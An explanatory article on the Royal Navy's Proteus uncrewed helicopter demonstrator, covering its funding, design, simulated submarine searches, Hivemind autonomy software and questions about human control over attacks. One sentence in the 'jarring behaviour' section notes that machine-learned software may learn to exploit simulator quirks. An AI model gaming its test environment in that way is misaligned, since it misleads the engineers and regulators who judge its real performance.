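# Project Proteus: the Royal Navy's uncrewed helicopter demonstrator

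## What Proteus is, who paid for it and what was built

Proteus is an uncrewed helicopter of about three tonnes, and only one exists. Leonardo, the Italian aerospace and defence company, designed and built it at Yeovil in Somerset for the UK Ministry of Defence, under a 2022 contract worth £60 million. The Ministry wanted to learn whether a large helicopter with nobody aboard or steering it from the ground could search for submarines and do other work at sea for the Royal Navy.

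Proteus flew for a total of about 15 minutes in January 2026, and the project is funded until mid-2027. Most of the current work is done on computers. Shephard's *Leonardo details Proteus’s path to autonomous anti-submarine missions for the Royal Navy* reports that in November 2026 Leonardo was evaluating Hivemind, autonomy software from the American firm Shield AI, in a computer model of the helicopter. The Navy hopes to use the results in its plan to move most of its aviation roles to uncrewed aircraft by about 2040.

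### How a helicopter finds a submarine

Radar and light hardly penetrate seawater, so navies look for submerged submarines mainly by sound. A helicopter can drop sonobuoys, small floating tubes that lower a microphone into the water and radio back what they pick up. Some only listen, while others send out a sound pulse and detect its echo. A single buoy may show little more than that something is there, so aircraft lay them in lines or grids and crews combine the signals from several to work out the object's position.

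A helicopter can also use dipping sonar, which it lowers into the sea on a cable while hovering. The crew listens, winches the sonar up, flies on a few miles and dips again. Magnetic anomaly detection uses a magnetometer to pick up the slight distortion that a submarine's steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field. The distortion fades quickly with distance, so crews use this method mostly to confirm a contact they already have.

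Naval News' *Leonardo awaits next steps for Proteus demonstrator* reports that Leonardo drew up payload concepts for all of these on Proteus, with sonobuoys in the short "G" size. The first tasks on the Ministry's list were narrower, and EX2's *Royal Navy develops three autonomous testbeds for ASW operations* describes them as dropping sonobuoys and relaying communications. The Aviationist (2026) suggests that in the simplest version, the aircraft might lay a pattern of buoys, or dip a sonar at preprogrammed points, and stream the data to a crewed helicopter, a ship or a shore station for processing.

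Merlin Mk2 helicopters do this work now, on patrols that the Royal Navy (2022) called lengthy and demanding when it announced the contract. The Navy argued that an uncrewed aircraft would not have to change crews because of fatigue, would keep people out of danger, might cost less in fuel, and would free the crewed helicopters for other jobs. If it found a submarine, it would alert a Merlin and call for support. Three years later, the Royal Navy (2025) put more emphasis on covering wider stretches of ocean for longer without straining aircrew.

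In *Proteus* (2025), Mark Andrew, Leonardo's project manager for autonomy, added that designing an aircraft without a crew saves weight that can go into fuel. It needs no seats, cockpit displays or mechanical linkages from a pilot's controls, and its designers can think differently about what happens in a crash. He also pointed to the Navy's shrinking budgets and its trouble recruiting and keeping people.

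The weight argument is hard to dispute. The savings in money and people are less certain, because a crewless helicopter still needs maintainers, a deck crew and somebody to set its tasks, and Leonardo has a commercial interest. Richard Scott (2026), in *Proteus RWUAS demonstrator performs first flight*, describes the project's aim as producing evidence that such an aircraft can do military work at sea with fewer people and at lower cost. On that account, lower cost is something the project has to demonstrate.

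### Demonstrator, digital twin, autonomy

A technology demonstrator is an aircraft that a company builds to produce evidence about a technology, not to enter service. Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness and industry, told Parliament in January 2026 that the project was testing how well a large uncrewed helicopter could fill a range of warfighting roles, and that the Navy would use the knowledge to develop an operational aircraft during the next decade (*Uncrewed Systems*, 2026). The UK Ministry of Defence has sometimes claimed more than this in its publicity. *Billion-pound helicopter deal secures 3,300 British jobs*, its press release of March 2026, said that Proteus had demonstrated that it could conduct a range of missions, including anti-submarine warfare, but it has done so only in simulation.

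The simulation has two parts. The digital twin is a detailed computer model of the helicopter, and the synthetic environment is the simulated sea around it, with its ships, submarines and sensors. Engineers can put new software into the twin, place a submarine in the synthetic sea and watch what the helicopter does. If the software fails, they lose some time but don't put an aircraft at risk. Leonardo's *Proteus Technology Demonstrator* describes the twin as a way to test, modify and validate systems before live trials, at lower cost and risk than in a traditional helicopter programme.

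Proteus also differs from the drones that most people have seen in the news, many of which are remotely piloted, meaning that a person on the ground flies them over a radio link. Proteus is autonomous, so a person sets the task and software on board works out how to carry it out. The Royal Navy describes the pilot as "tasking the aircraft rather than flying it". The Navy says an operator always has control of the system, which works within safe limits and rules of engagement that people fix beforehand. Leonardo hopes that one operator could eventually look after several aircraft, which would be impractical if each needed continuous steering.

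### The money, from 2013 to 2027

Proteus is Phase 3A of the Ministry's Rotary Wing Uncrewed Air System (RWUAS) research, which began well before the aircraft existed.

The work began on 12 August 2013 with a £2.3 million contract for AgustaWestland, the Anglo-Italian helicopter maker that later became part of Leonardo. Shephard's *AUVSI 2013* (2013) lists Qinetiq, Northrop Grumman, Lockheed Martin and Boeing among AgustaWestland's competitors, and BAE Systems, Thales UK and Selex ES among its partners. The team used an existing light helicopter, the SW-4 Solo, which can fly with or without a pilot, and took it to Llanbedr airfield in Wales in May 2015. FlightGlobal reported that it made 26 flights there over 27 hours, with 22 simulated launches and recoveries to test whether it could land on a pitching and rolling deck. Leonardo's *Finmeccanica* (2015) describes these as automatic simulated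 deck landings. Operators also uploaded points of interest to the control station, and the Solo flew the tracks that the system generated from them.

The landings did not involve a ship, and the Solo was a proven aircraft, so it was comparatively cheap to fly. Even so, the first and smallest contract paid for more than a hundred times as much flying as Proteus has done.

Phase 2, a two-year research contract worth £8 million, followed in February 2017. Leonardo's *Rotary Wing uncrewed Air System* (2017) calls the sum a joint investment by the company and the Ministry but doesn't give the split. The work was to finish research left over from Phase 1, then study how uncrewed helicopters might fit into future fleets and what regulations they would need.

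The large commitment was a four-year, £60 million contract for a flying demonstrator, awarded in 2022. Scott and Naval News both date the award to June, but the Navy announced it on 21 July, which is probably why Leonardo's accounts give July. The contract also had an industrial purpose. ASDNews' *Future of UK Uncrewed Military VTOL Technology is Secure* (2022) mentions sustaining and growing design skills in the UK, and the Navy expected the work to support up to 100 engineering jobs at Yeovil.

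It is less clear whether the next sum was for Proteus. On 15 December 2025 the UK Ministry of Defence's *Rapid £140 million boost for drone and counter-drone tech* announced £7.5 million for "a new uncrewed helicopter". It described flight trials as "already underway", although Proteus did not fly until the following month. When an MP asked whether this helicopter was Proteus, Pollard (2026), in *Uncrewed Systems*, did not directly confirm it. He replied on 5 January that the helicopter was part of a move towards a mixed crewed and uncrewed air wing "which includes Project PROTEUS", and that UK Defence Innovation, the Ministry's new innovation body, funded Proteus. Janes, the defence publisher, took the money to be for the Proteus demonstrator, and the Ministry's description fits no other aircraft the Navy has.

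It is unknown whether the £7.5 million is additional to the £60 million, but it is more likely to be part of it. The Ministry listed the £7.5 million under "this year's investment", which would fit an instalment on a contract in its last months. Pollard (2026), in *Unmanned Air Systems*, also still described a £60 million programme on 25 February, ten weeks after the package came out, though he may have been repeating the value of the 2022 contract.

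By then the contract was nearing its end and nobody had promised anything to follow it. Adam Wardrope, Leonardo's vice-president for market development in the UK, told reporters at Yeovil on 19 February that the company had no flight planned for the next 12 months. FlightGlobal quoted him as saying that talks with the Navy about more money were "reasonably advanced", but much depended on the Defence Investment Plan, which the government had repeatedly delayed.

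The promise came sooner than that, on 2 March, when the Ministry chose Leonardo's AW149, a conventional crewed helicopter, for a £1 billion order and said it would also invest further in Proteus. Ministers repeated this to Parliament the next day in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), but gave no amount. Breaking Defense noted the omission, and FlightGlobal reported only that the sum was probably in the millions of pounds. Asked how the £1 billion was divided, Pollard (2026), in *Military Aircraft*, answered on 9 March that none of it was for Proteus and that the Ministry would publish information on the additional funding "in due course".

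At the Farnborough air show in July 2026, Nigel Colman, who runs Leonardo's UK helicopter business, confirmed that the funding now ran to mid-2027. This is presumably the money ministers had promised in March. Neither the Ministry nor Leonardo appears to have published the amount, so the full cost of the work is not public. The three contracts with known values total £70.3 million, including whatever Leonardo put into the 2017 phase.

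### Who does what

Four bodies have a hand in Proteus, and accounts of the project do not always keep them apart.

- **Leonardo** designs, builds and tests the aircraft and its software.
- **Defence Equipment and Support** is the Ministry's procurement body. Its Future Capability Group awarded the 2022 contract, and a team now called Future Capability Innovation manages the work together with Leonardo.
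- **Anti-Submarine Warfare Spearhead** is the Navy programme that sponsored Proteus. Drone Wars UK (2025), a group that monitors British military drones, puts it at £400 million over seven years. It has also produced Cetus, a 12-metre uncrewed submarine, and Scylla, an uncrewed vehicle that a submarine can launch and recover through a torpedo tube.
- **UK Defence Innovation** dates from July 2025 and has a budget of at least £400 million a year. It is the body that Pollard named as the funder in January 2026.

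Leonardo, however, says the money comes through Spearhead. Both accounts can be right, since EX2 credits UK Defence Innovation with championing the way Spearhead was run, and the newer body may well have taken over a budget that began with the Navy. Neither Pollard nor Leonardo explains the arrangement. If all £60 million came from Spearhead, Proteus took about 15 per cent of Spearhead's budget.

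The Ministry and Leonardo ran the contract in an unusual way for a military aircraft. Leonardo dropped the usual large design reviews, at which the customer examines and approves the whole design before the manufacturer moves to the next stage. Its head of future programmes, Martyn Ashford, told Richard Scott (2023), in *DSEI 2023*, that small teams instead worked in monthly "sprints", each with its own piece of work to finish, and that a system concept review was held every three months to check the health of the programme. Ashford called the contract "agile" and "outcomes-based".

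The method comes from software companies, and it suits software best. A team that shows its work every month finds mistakes early, and the customer can change its mind without the team having to redo the whole design. The method is harder to apply to an airframe because parts are expensive to change once made. When Ashford was speaking in September 2023, Leonardo had settled the architecture of the flight control system and defined most of the avionics, but was only starting detailed design of the airframe.

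Design and manufacture were quick, together taking less than two and a half years according to the Royal Navy. The first flight missed its 2025 date by only days, which Scott blames on bad weather at the airfield in December. It is unclear how much of the speed came from the sprints, because Leonardo also saved a great deal of work by taking the most demanding mechanical parts from one of its existing helicopters.

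### The aircraft

That helicopter is the AW09, a light single-engine type. Proteus uses its engine, rotors, gearboxes and other rotating parts. Michael Schunke, Leonardo's programme manager, told FlightGlobal that the airframe was "completely new" and that his team had designed it for uncrewed flight from the start. Army Recognition's *Leonardo’s Proteus becomes UK Royal Navy’s first autonomous helicopter to fly* (2026) calls it a modified AW09 airframe, but Schunke is better placed to know, and Naval News also reports a new structure. The confusion is understandable, because both aircraft have a five-bladed main rotor and a shrouded tail rotor, which spins inside a ring in the tail. Army Recognition adds that the airframe has more than 40 parts made of advanced composites, to save weight and resist corrosion at sea.

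Starting from scratch let Leonardo put the avionics and sensors in the nose and leave nearly all the space behind them empty. The payload bay has room for two standard NATO pallets. A ship's crew is meant to be able to swap one load for another, so that the same aircraft could lay sonobuoys one day and carry stores the next. Shephard's *Proteus*, a Leonardo-sponsored article, describes containerised equipment that customers could fit without a long integration programme each time. That would matter a good deal to a navy with few aircraft, but for now it is a design aim.

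Sources disagree about how much Proteus can lift. FlightGlobal and Leonardo's sponsored article both give one tonne. The Royal Navy said "up to one tonne" in December 2025, but six weeks later the Royal Navy (2026) said "greater than one-tonne". Naval News reports that the bay is designed for about 1,500 kg. One tonne is the safer figure for the demonstrator. The larger number may be the load the bay can bear, or it may belong to a later aircraft. Leonardo's sponsored article says the company aims to raise payload above 50 per cent in production models, and half of three tonnes is 1,500 kg.

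The difference matters because a heavier payload can reduce the amount of fuel the helicopter can carry. Its empty weight, fuel and payload together cannot exceed the maximum take-off weight, which for Proteus is 3,000 kg. If the aircraft is already at that limit with 1,000 kg of payload, increasing the payload to 1,500 kg means carrying 500 kg less fuel.

Leonardo's endurance figure of around eight hours is for a "basic surveillance fit", a camera system and transponders that identify aircraft and ships. That is a light load. To illustrate how much this helps, using invented but plausible numbers, suppose the empty helicopter weighs 1,300 kg, leaving 1,700 kg for fuel and payload. With 100 kg of surveillance equipment, it could carry 1,600 kg of fuel, if its tanks were big enough, and using all of it in eight hours would mean burning 200 kg an hour. At that rate, a one-tonne payload would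 leave room for three and a half hours' fuel, and a 1,500 kg payload would leave room for one hour's, with no reserve.

The real figures will differ, but Proteus is very unlikely to be able to carry one tonne for eight hours. Submarine hunting requires a compromise between payload and endurance, which depends partly on the sensor. An aircraft that drops sonobuoys gets lighter as it works, whereas one with a dipping sonar carries the winch and cable for the whole flight and has to hover to use it, which takes more power than cruising.

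## How the aircraft is meant to make its own decisions

Leonardo treats the helicopter as the less important part of Proteus. At the DSEI arms fair in London in September 2025, Colman called the autonomy software the project's "brains" and the airframe a temporary "body". According to UK Defence Journal, he said that with the right software and accreditation "you can put that into anything", and pointed to Leonardo's own helicopters, from the Wildcat to the 16-tonne AW101.

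Colman has a commercial interest in the claim, but it is reasonable up to a point. Software that plans a search needs the aircraft's speed, fuel endurance and payload, which engineers can supply as easily for one helicopter as for another. The software that keeps the aircraft in the air is much harder to move, because every type of helicopter handles differently.

Leonardo also wants to use fewer people. Mike Roberts, who markets the company's uncrewed systems, told Naval News that the design gave the company the opportunity to move to "one operator, multiple assets". How many aircraft one person can manage depends on how much attention each needs. If each needs ten minutes of an operator's time in every hour, one operator could in theory look after six. In practice, several aircraft hunting the same submarine would probably all need decisions at once when one of them found it. Leonardo has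 simulated three aircraft working together, but its accounts don't give the number or workload of the people supervising them.

### Flight control and mission autonomy

A helicopter won't stay level by itself for long, so flight control software measures its tilt and drift and corrects the pitch of the rotor blades many times a second. Mission autonomy software works more slowly. It chooses where the aircraft should go and what it should do there, then gives the flight control software targets such as a heading, a speed and a height.

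The first flight was mainly a test of the lower layer. Proteus carried out a short test routine, and the Royal Navy says the aircraft operated its flying controls independently while test pilots monitored it from the ground. That is an achievement for a new airframe, but an aircraft can follow a routine without deciding anything about a mission. Giovanni Novembrini, who is responsible for autonomy in Leonardo's helicopter research team, defines it in Leonardo Helicopters' *Autonomy* as a level of decision-making, such as altering a search pattern to get the best outcome or adapting the mission to what the sensors pick up.

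Leonardo also distinguishes task-based from objective-based autonomy, without defining either. Task-based autonomy probably means that the operator assigns jobs one at a time ("search this square", "lay a line of buoys here") and the software works out how to do each. Objective-based autonomy probably means that the operator states the desired result, such as knowing whether a submarine is in a certain strait, and the software draws up the list of jobs and divides them among the aircraft if there are several. One person could hardly run several aircraft without this, because the planning work would otherwise grow with each aircraft added.

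### The two simulated demonstrations

Work on the mission software sped up in September 2023. According to Andrew, Leonardo's engineers turned at that point from flight software they had developed from the company's existing products to the needs of the Proteus mission system. In July 2024, they showed the Ministry an anti-submarine "FIND" mission in the synthetic environment, in which one simulated aircraft used task-based autonomy to locate and classify a submarine.

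The May 2025 demonstration used three aircraft and objective-based planning for a different job, wide-area surveillance, which means tracking what is in a large stretch of sea. The aircraft combined data from cameras, radar and the Automatic Identification System (AIS), through which ships broadcast their identity and position by transponder. This is called data fusion. If radar detects a vessel where AIS reports a named ship, fusion software can treat the two as one ship. A radar contact with no AIS signal deserves a closer look, perhaps with a camera. The three aircraft built up a picture of their surroundings and sent it to a ship's combat management system, the computer system a warship's crew uses to follow events around the ship. They also passed tasks to one another without an operator's input.

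None of those sensors is much use against a submerged submarine, although radar might detect a periscope. Yet Colman told reporters in September 2025 that three simulated aircraft had received an anti-submarine mission and divided the work among themselves, and that senior naval officers had seen this "in recent months". Either the May demonstration also included a submarine, which Andrew didn't mention, or Leonardo staged a separate demonstration. The first is more likely, because the company's sponsored article in Shephard, published after the first flight, still describes the May 2025 demonstration as the latest. It would be useful to know which is right, because dividing up ships that radar can detect is much easier than dividing up the hunt for a submarine whose position is uncertain.

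### A submarine search, step by step

In the hypothetical mission below, a ship sends Proteus to look for a submarine in a stretch of the North Atlantic. The real aircraft has done only the basic flying in this example.

1. The operator gives the aircraft an objective, an area and the limits it must keep to. Leonardo simulated objective-based planning in May 2025.
2. The software plans a route. Leonardo has simulated this too, including changes of route when a sensor picks something up. The Royal Navy also plans for the software to use information from allied ships, helicopters, submarines and detection systems to calculate where a search has the best chance.
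3. The aircraft flies out and drops sonobuoys in a pattern. This is still only planned for the real aircraft. Leonardo may have simulated it in July 2024, but Andrew doesn't name the sensors in that demonstration.
4. Computers on board process the sound that the buoys radio back, filtering out waves, shipping and whales and looking for the steady tones of machinery. Naval News reports that Leonardo developed the mission system to do much of its processing on board. Real buoys in a real sea have yet to test it.
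5. The software joins successive detections into a track, an estimate of where the object is and where it is heading. Leonardo must have simulated at least part of this in July 2024, since the aircraft located the submarine.
6. The software makes a first classification, judging whether the object is a submarine or something else. Leonardo simulated this in July 2024.
7. If the aircraft can't finish a task, perhaps because it is low on fuel, it hands the task to another. Leonardo simulated handovers in May 2025.
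8. The aircraft reports to the ship. Leonardo simulated this in May 2025 with a surveillance picture, and the Navy's plan is for the aircraft to report submarines to the mission commander in the same way.

The track in step 5 depends on simple geometry. Two buoys that can measure direction might sit 4 km apart on an east-west line. If the western buoy picks up a noise to the north-east and the eastern buoy picks it up to the north-west, the two lines cross 2 km north of the midpoint. If the crossing point has moved 1.5 km east ten minutes later, the object is travelling at 9 km/h, or about five knots. But the measurements are rough. An error of five degrees at one buoy moves its line by about 250 metres at that distance, and the buoys may detect a quiet submarine only intermittently. The software has to decide whether two faint detections belong to one object or two, and whether to use more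 buoys to find out.

If the aircraft processes the sound on board, it can send the ship a track and a classification, which take up far less space in a radio message than the raw sound from a dozen buoys. But people on the ship then receive a conclusion and may not have the evidence to check it.

Novembrini puts autonomous search, swarming drones and teamwork between crewed and uncrewed aircraft "further into the 2030s", which is later than the demonstrations might suggest. He was describing a roadmap for Leonardo's helicopters in general, and a company can simulate a function long before it can sell it and get regulators to approve it. Still, his dates suggest that Leonardo expects several years of work between the simulated searches and an aircraft that can do them routinely.

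### "Jarring" behaviour

Andrew wrote that some of the decisions in the May 2025 demonstration were "jarring to a human to observe". One aircraft that couldn't complete a task handed it to another, which accepted it and carried it out with no operator involved. Aircraft changed their routes in response to their sensors. They also made what he called non-repeating cover breaks, flying off in different directions with no set pattern. He didn't give the purpose, but unpredictable movements would presumably make the aircraft harder for a submarine's crew to avoid.

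He thinks Leonardo should embrace this. Pilots fly the way they learned to and avoid sharp, frequent turns because these are unpleasant, but neither habit is necessarily best for finding a submarine.

He also calls it "learned behaviour", which is harder to interpret. In machine learning, a program might run a simulated search thousands of times, receive a score for each attempt and adjust itself to score higher. No engineer writes down the resulting behaviour, and the reason for it can be hard to work out. But ordinary written rules could produce everything on Andrew's list, and even a one-line rule may produce behaviour that startles somebody watching. For example, each aircraft could estimate how long it would need for a task, with the task going to the one with the lowest estimate. If one aircraft is too short of fuel to finish, another needs 40 minutes and the third needs 25, the third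 takes over.

Leonardo has said it uses machine learning algorithms with the digital twin. Andrew doesn't explain which parts of the mission software Leonardo trained this way, on what data, or whether they would keep changing in service. Anyone who has to approve the aircraft will need to know, because engineers can see what a written rule does by reading it, but can judge trained behaviour only by testing it in a great many situations. Training also sometimes teaches a program to exploit quirks of the simulator that don't exist at sea.

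Andrew concludes that independent decision-making "can deliver more effective results", but he gives no figures. Leonardo's accounts of the two demonstrations contain no detection rates, false-alarm rates or comparison with a Merlin crew. The company may well have such figures, since Roberts told Naval News that it had generated a lot of evidence for its customer but couldn't disclose it. Some secrecy is to be expected, because detection ranges would be useful to an enemy submarine's crew.

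Without figures, "located and classified the submarine" could describe anything from one success to hundreds. False alarms matter especially because each one could send a Merlin on a wasted flight, and Proteus is supposed to free crewed helicopters for other work. In a hypothetical example, software correctly flags 95 per cent of submarines and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everything else. If only one contact in a hundred is a submarine, a hundred contacts will produce about one true alert and five false ones.

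### Hivemind

On 29 October 2026 Shield AI announced that Leonardo would use its Hivemind software development kit on Proteus. *Leonardo selects Hivemind to further Proteus development* (Felstead, 2026) lists the intended uses as anti-submarine warfare, surveillance and reconnaissance, and carrying supplies through contested areas. According to Felstead, the aircraft made its first flight with autonomy software that Leonardo designed itself and will develop further with Hivemind.

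A development kit is a set of ready-made parts and tools that a customer uses to build its own program. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Leonardo Bought the Autonomy, Not the Autopilot* (2026), a blog post on the business side of the deal, Leonardo also gets a simulation environment and some baseline autonomy algorithms. Leonardo's engineers write the mission code on top, including the acoustic search patterns, the logic for choosing routes and the rules for handing control back to a person, while Shield AI keeps the core. Felstead reports that Hivemind's users own what they build and can maintain it independently.

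Leonardo regards its own software as the product, but it probably bought in software partly to save time. Terrill (2026), in *Shield AI software cuts autonomous flight development to six weeks*, reports Shield AI's claim that Hivemind got Honeywell Aerospace to autonomous flight in six weeks instead of 54. The 54 weeks is an estimate of how long the work would have taken from scratch, so nobody has measured the saving, and Honeywell was flying a surveillance mission, not listening for submarines. But many drone makers need software that can follow routes, avoid obstacles and coordinate several aircraft. Leonardo's particular knowledge is in helicopters and submarine hunting, so it makes sense for its engineers to concentrate on those.

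The agreement complicates Leonardo's sales argument. UK Defence Journal reported that at DSEI in 2025 Leonardo presented the work as sovereign and exportable, and mentioned its efforts to keep Proteus free of ITAR, the American arms-export rules. Those rules can give the US government a say over who buys a foreign aircraft that contains American military technology. Shield AI is based in San Diego, and if the rules cover Hivemind's core, they could affect sales to countries such as Japan, which Leonardo had named as a possible partner. The companies have not disclosed the licence's value or duration, and Nexithon Technologies points out that Leonardo's independence will depend partly on its contract rights and the export-control terms.

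Leonardo plans for Proteus to carry out fully autonomous anti-submarine missions as it integrates Hivemind, Shephard reports, but the company has so far evaluated the software only on the digital twin. On other aircraft, Hivemind has moved from simulation to software tests with a simulated aircraft, then to tests on the actual computers, and finally to supervised flight. An Army Recognition article, which the Ukrainian site Internetua summarised on 5 November, found no confirmation that Proteus had completed any of these stages and gave no date for a flight with Hivemind.

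Hivemind has already flown on a helicopter of similar size, the Airbus H145, in a US Marine Corps programme to supply scattered units. The latest tests took place at Grand Prairie, Texas, according to Shield AI's *Airbus and Lakota Connector partners successfully execute fourth autonomous flight test period* (2026). The H145 flew from one point to another while cameras and other sensors scanned the landing area. The team first parked a large SUV in the middle of the area, then tried smaller objects at various distances from the touchdown point. They also varied the heading, height and distance of the approach. Shield AI's *Powered by Hivemind* reports that the software detected obstacles and took the helicopter to another landing zone without commands from the crew.

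The software worked through the H145's existing autopilot, adjusting the flight path as a pilot would. This supports Colman's view that mission software can move from one helicopter to another. It is weaker evidence about submarine hunting, because an SUV on a landing pad is in plain view and the testers knew where it was. Shield AI gives no success rate, and the tests so far have used prepared landing pads, with fields and rough ground to come later.

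### Who would decide to attack

Andrew and Naval News mention only a mission to "find" submarines. Colman went further at DSEI, saying that the three simulated aircraft had orders to "find, fix and kill the submarine" and then decided among themselves which was best placed to deal with the threat. In military usage, to fix a target is to locate it precisely enough to attack it. UK Defence Journal's report does not specify whether the simulation included releasing a weapon and, if it did, whether a person had to approve it. The Royal Navy has listed weapon delivery among the tasks a helicopter like Proteus could perform.

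Under the Navy's 2022 plan, Proteus would call in a Merlin, whose crew would decide on the scene what to do next. This avoided much of the difficulty, but the crew's decision would still rest partly on the software's classification. The crew could form its own view if it received the underlying sound as well as the label, but sending the sound takes up the radio capacity that processing on board is meant to save.

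The Navy's assurance that an operator always has control of Proteus could cover very different arrangements. An operator who approves each important action has much more control than one who loses contact and must rely on limits set beforehand. Proteus could well lose contact on long patrols over the Atlantic, where an enemy might also jam radio signals, so it would need a rule for that situation. The safest rule would let it keep searching and tracking but never attack.

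*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry's 2022 policy paper on military AI, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That involvement can be real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. The Navy's description of Proteus is compatible with this policy, but its announcements of the ground runs and the first flight don't mention the policy or explain what involvement would be appropriate in a submarine hunt.

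The choice of Hivemind doesn't settle the matter either. Shield AI is also integrating it into LUCAS, a programme for drones that destroy themselves when they attack. Defence Industry Europe's *Shield AI selected to integrate Hivemind autonomy software into LUCAS one-way attack* describes the software as enabling aircraft to sense, decide and act without human intervention, and reports that Shield AI wants to shorten the time between detection and action. Engineers can make this kind of software wait for a person's approval, but this slows it down, and an operator with more aircraft has less time to consider each decision.

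Ministers have said little that helps. In December 2025 an MP asked which weapons the Ministry would buy for the "new uncrewed helicopter" in its £140 million drone package. Pollard replied on 8 January that it had not yet bought any for the project, which aimed to find the best means of "countering air-to-air threats" and might not involve a weapon at all. That description doesn't fit a submarine hunter, so he may have been describing another project in the package, which also covered counter-drone technology. His answer is therefore poor evidence about Proteus, and it doesn't mention torpedoes or who would authorise their use.

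## Whether simulation can replace flight testing

Leonardo has demonstrated the mission software almost entirely in simulation, and thinks the helicopter hardly needs to fly. The Royal Navy expected much more flying when it announced the contract.

### The delays and the first flight

In 2022 Leonardo and the Navy both said the first flight would take place in 2025. On 7 January 2025 Leonardo narrowed this to the middle of the year. Scott, in *Proteus RWUAS set for mid-2025 flight-testing*, put the aircraft at about 70 per cent complete at that point. By June the date had moved to the third or fourth quarter, according to Roberts in Shephard's *Leonardo’s Proteus structural tests “nearing completion” ahead of first flight* (2025).

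Leonardo ran the helicopter on the ground at Yeovil in November, starting its engine and turning its rotors in front of senior naval officers. Scott, in *Proteus RWUAS completes ground runs ahead of flight tests*, expected the first flights in December, but bad weather pushed them into the new year. The UK Ministry of Defence release of 15 December may have mentioned flight trials prematurely because of that schedule, or its writer may have been counting the ground runs.

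The weather accounts for only the last few weeks of the delay. Neither Leonardo nor the Navy appears to have explained the slip from the middle of 2025, which probably took more time away from flight testing. Ashford had told Janes (2023) that the contract would finish in early 2026, so a first flight in January left very little time for more flying, compared with about six months if the aircraft had first flown in the summer.

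New helicopters from Yeovil often make their first flights there, but Leonardo took Proteus to Predannack, a satellite airfield of the naval air station at Culdrose in Cornwall. The Aviationist's *Proteus Autonomous Helicopter Completes Maiden Flight* (2026) points to the airspace as the reason. An uncrewed aircraft at this early stage has to stay well away from other traffic, and Predannack has a segregated corridor leading to military exercise areas over open water.

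Leonardo also needed permission to fly, and Naval News reports that the UK's military airworthiness regulator granted a full military permit. Such a permit lets a developer fly a particular aircraft for testing, within set conditions, but does not approve the type for service. The conditions for Proteus are not public. Because Proteus had not yet flown, the evidence for the permit must have come from analysis, simulation and ground tests, as with any new aircraft.

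According to Naval News, Proteus flew twice on 10 January 2026. On 16 January the Royal Navy announced a single "maiden flight", which Army Recognition dated to the 16th. The Aviationist counted two flights in its January article but wrote in July that the aircraft had flown on only one occasion. Its two articles can both be right if the flights took place on the same day.

Leonardo then took the helicopter back to Yeovil by road for maintenance and showed it at Farnborough in July. Neither the company nor the Navy appears to have announced another flight since.

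### What the flights tested

The supervised test routine in January showed Leonardo that the new airframe, the AW09's rotors and the flight control software work together, at least briefly and presumably in fair weather. The aircraft was in the air for about 15 minutes, roughly 3 per cent of an eight-hour patrol. Leonardo has not published the height, speed or wind conditions.

On 21 July 2022, the Royal Navy said that trials would test whether the aircraft could drop sonobuoys, and that Leonardo would try it on the long submarine patrols that Merlins fly. But in *UK MOD approves Proteus VTOL demo flight for unmanned tech* (2022), published the same day, Leonardo committed itself only to flying a prototype, and the headline referred to a "demonstration flight", in the singular.

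The contract is not public, so it is hard to know which description matches it more closely. Pollard told Parliament on 8 January 2026, two days before the aircraft flew, that the project would "culminate with the first flight", which fits Leonardo's version. But a month earlier, The Aviationist's *Royal Navy's Autonomous Helicopter 'Proteus' Completes Ground Testing* (2025) had said the flight tests were mainly meant to prove that Proteus could hunt submarines, with search patterns at sea and sonobuoy launchers.

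| Planned or expected | Where it was announced or reported | Public record so far |
|---|---|---|
| First flight | Leonardo and Royal Navy, 2022 | Two short flights in January 2026 |
| Dropping sonobuoys | Royal Navy, 2022; The Aviationist, 2025 | No report of it in flight |
| Long anti-submarine patrols | Royal Navy, 2022 | A submarine search in simulation only |
| Search patterns at sea | The Aviationist, 2025 | Simulation only |
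| Resupply between ships | Royal Navy, 2022, as a use to study | Leonardo has modelled transport missions |
| Casualty evacuation | Royal Navy, 2022, as a use to study | No sign that Leonardo has assessed it |

The last row follows from a remark by Roberts, who told FlightGlobal that Leonardo had assessed almost every role of the Navy's crewed aircraft "bar carrying people".

There is also no public report of Proteus landing on a ship, flying over rough sea or carrying mission equipment in its payload bay. The Navy did not list deck landing among the trials in 2022, but a helicopter must be able to do it to serve on a frigate. Internetua notes that the limits for operating Proteus from a ship remain undisclosed.

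Proteus may have lost some flights to the delay, but probably not many. In September 2025, when Leonardo still expected to fly the aircraft that year, Colman told reporters that he saw no need to fly it at all.

### Leonardo's argument

Colman's remark in September came with a concession: "our customer and our partner wants us to do that, so we fly". At Farnborough the following July, he said that Proteus had "only needed to fly once" and that money was "best spent" on simulation and mission systems. The two remarks fit together if the one flight was needed mainly because the customer had asked for it. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

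1. The new and difficult part of Proteus is the autonomy software.
2. Leonardo can run the real software in simulation.
3. The operational aircraft will have a different airframe, so measurements of how this one flies will soon be out of date.
4. A pound therefore buys more knowledge in simulation than in the air.

The first claim is mostly right about hunting submarines but less so about flying. Scott reported in January 2025 that Leonardo also described Proteus as a testbed for flight control laws, the rules that the flight control software follows. Those rules work only if they suit how a real airframe behaves.

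Running real software in simulation is a standard and powerful method. Engineers connect the aircraft's own computers to a simulator, which supplies artificial readings for height, speed and position. The computers send commands to the rotor controls, and the simulator calculates how the helicopter would have moved. This cycle repeats many times a second. Colman told UK Defence Journal that Leonardo's demonstrations included both real hardware and the real software, and Roberts has mentioned a "full systems integration rig". Engineers can use such a set-up to find out what happens when a sensor fails or the radio link drops.

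Simulation is also much faster. One helicopter flying one search a day would need nearly three years to complete a thousand four-hour searches. A hundred copies of the simulation, running in real time, would need 40 hours.

Leonardo also couldn't prove by flying alone that Proteus is reliable. If the chance of a serious failure is the same on every flight, the company would need about 3,000 flights without a serious failure to be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below one in a thousand. No demonstrator is likely to fly that often. At the same level of confidence, two flights without a serious failure can't rule out a failure rate of three in four. Any convincing case for the aircraft's safety will therefore have to rely heavily on simulation and analysis.

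The airframe is also a good reason not to spend heavily on taking this particular helicopter to sea. Colman said that a shrouded tail rotor was probably not ideal in high winds on the back of a ship in the North Atlantic. If the operational aircraft has a different tail, months spent measuring how Proteus handles there would teach Leonardo little about its successor. But this argument does not fit easily with the Royal Navy announcement of December 2025, in which Colman described Proteus, which had not yet flown, as doing its processing on board while operating in "high sea states and strong winds".

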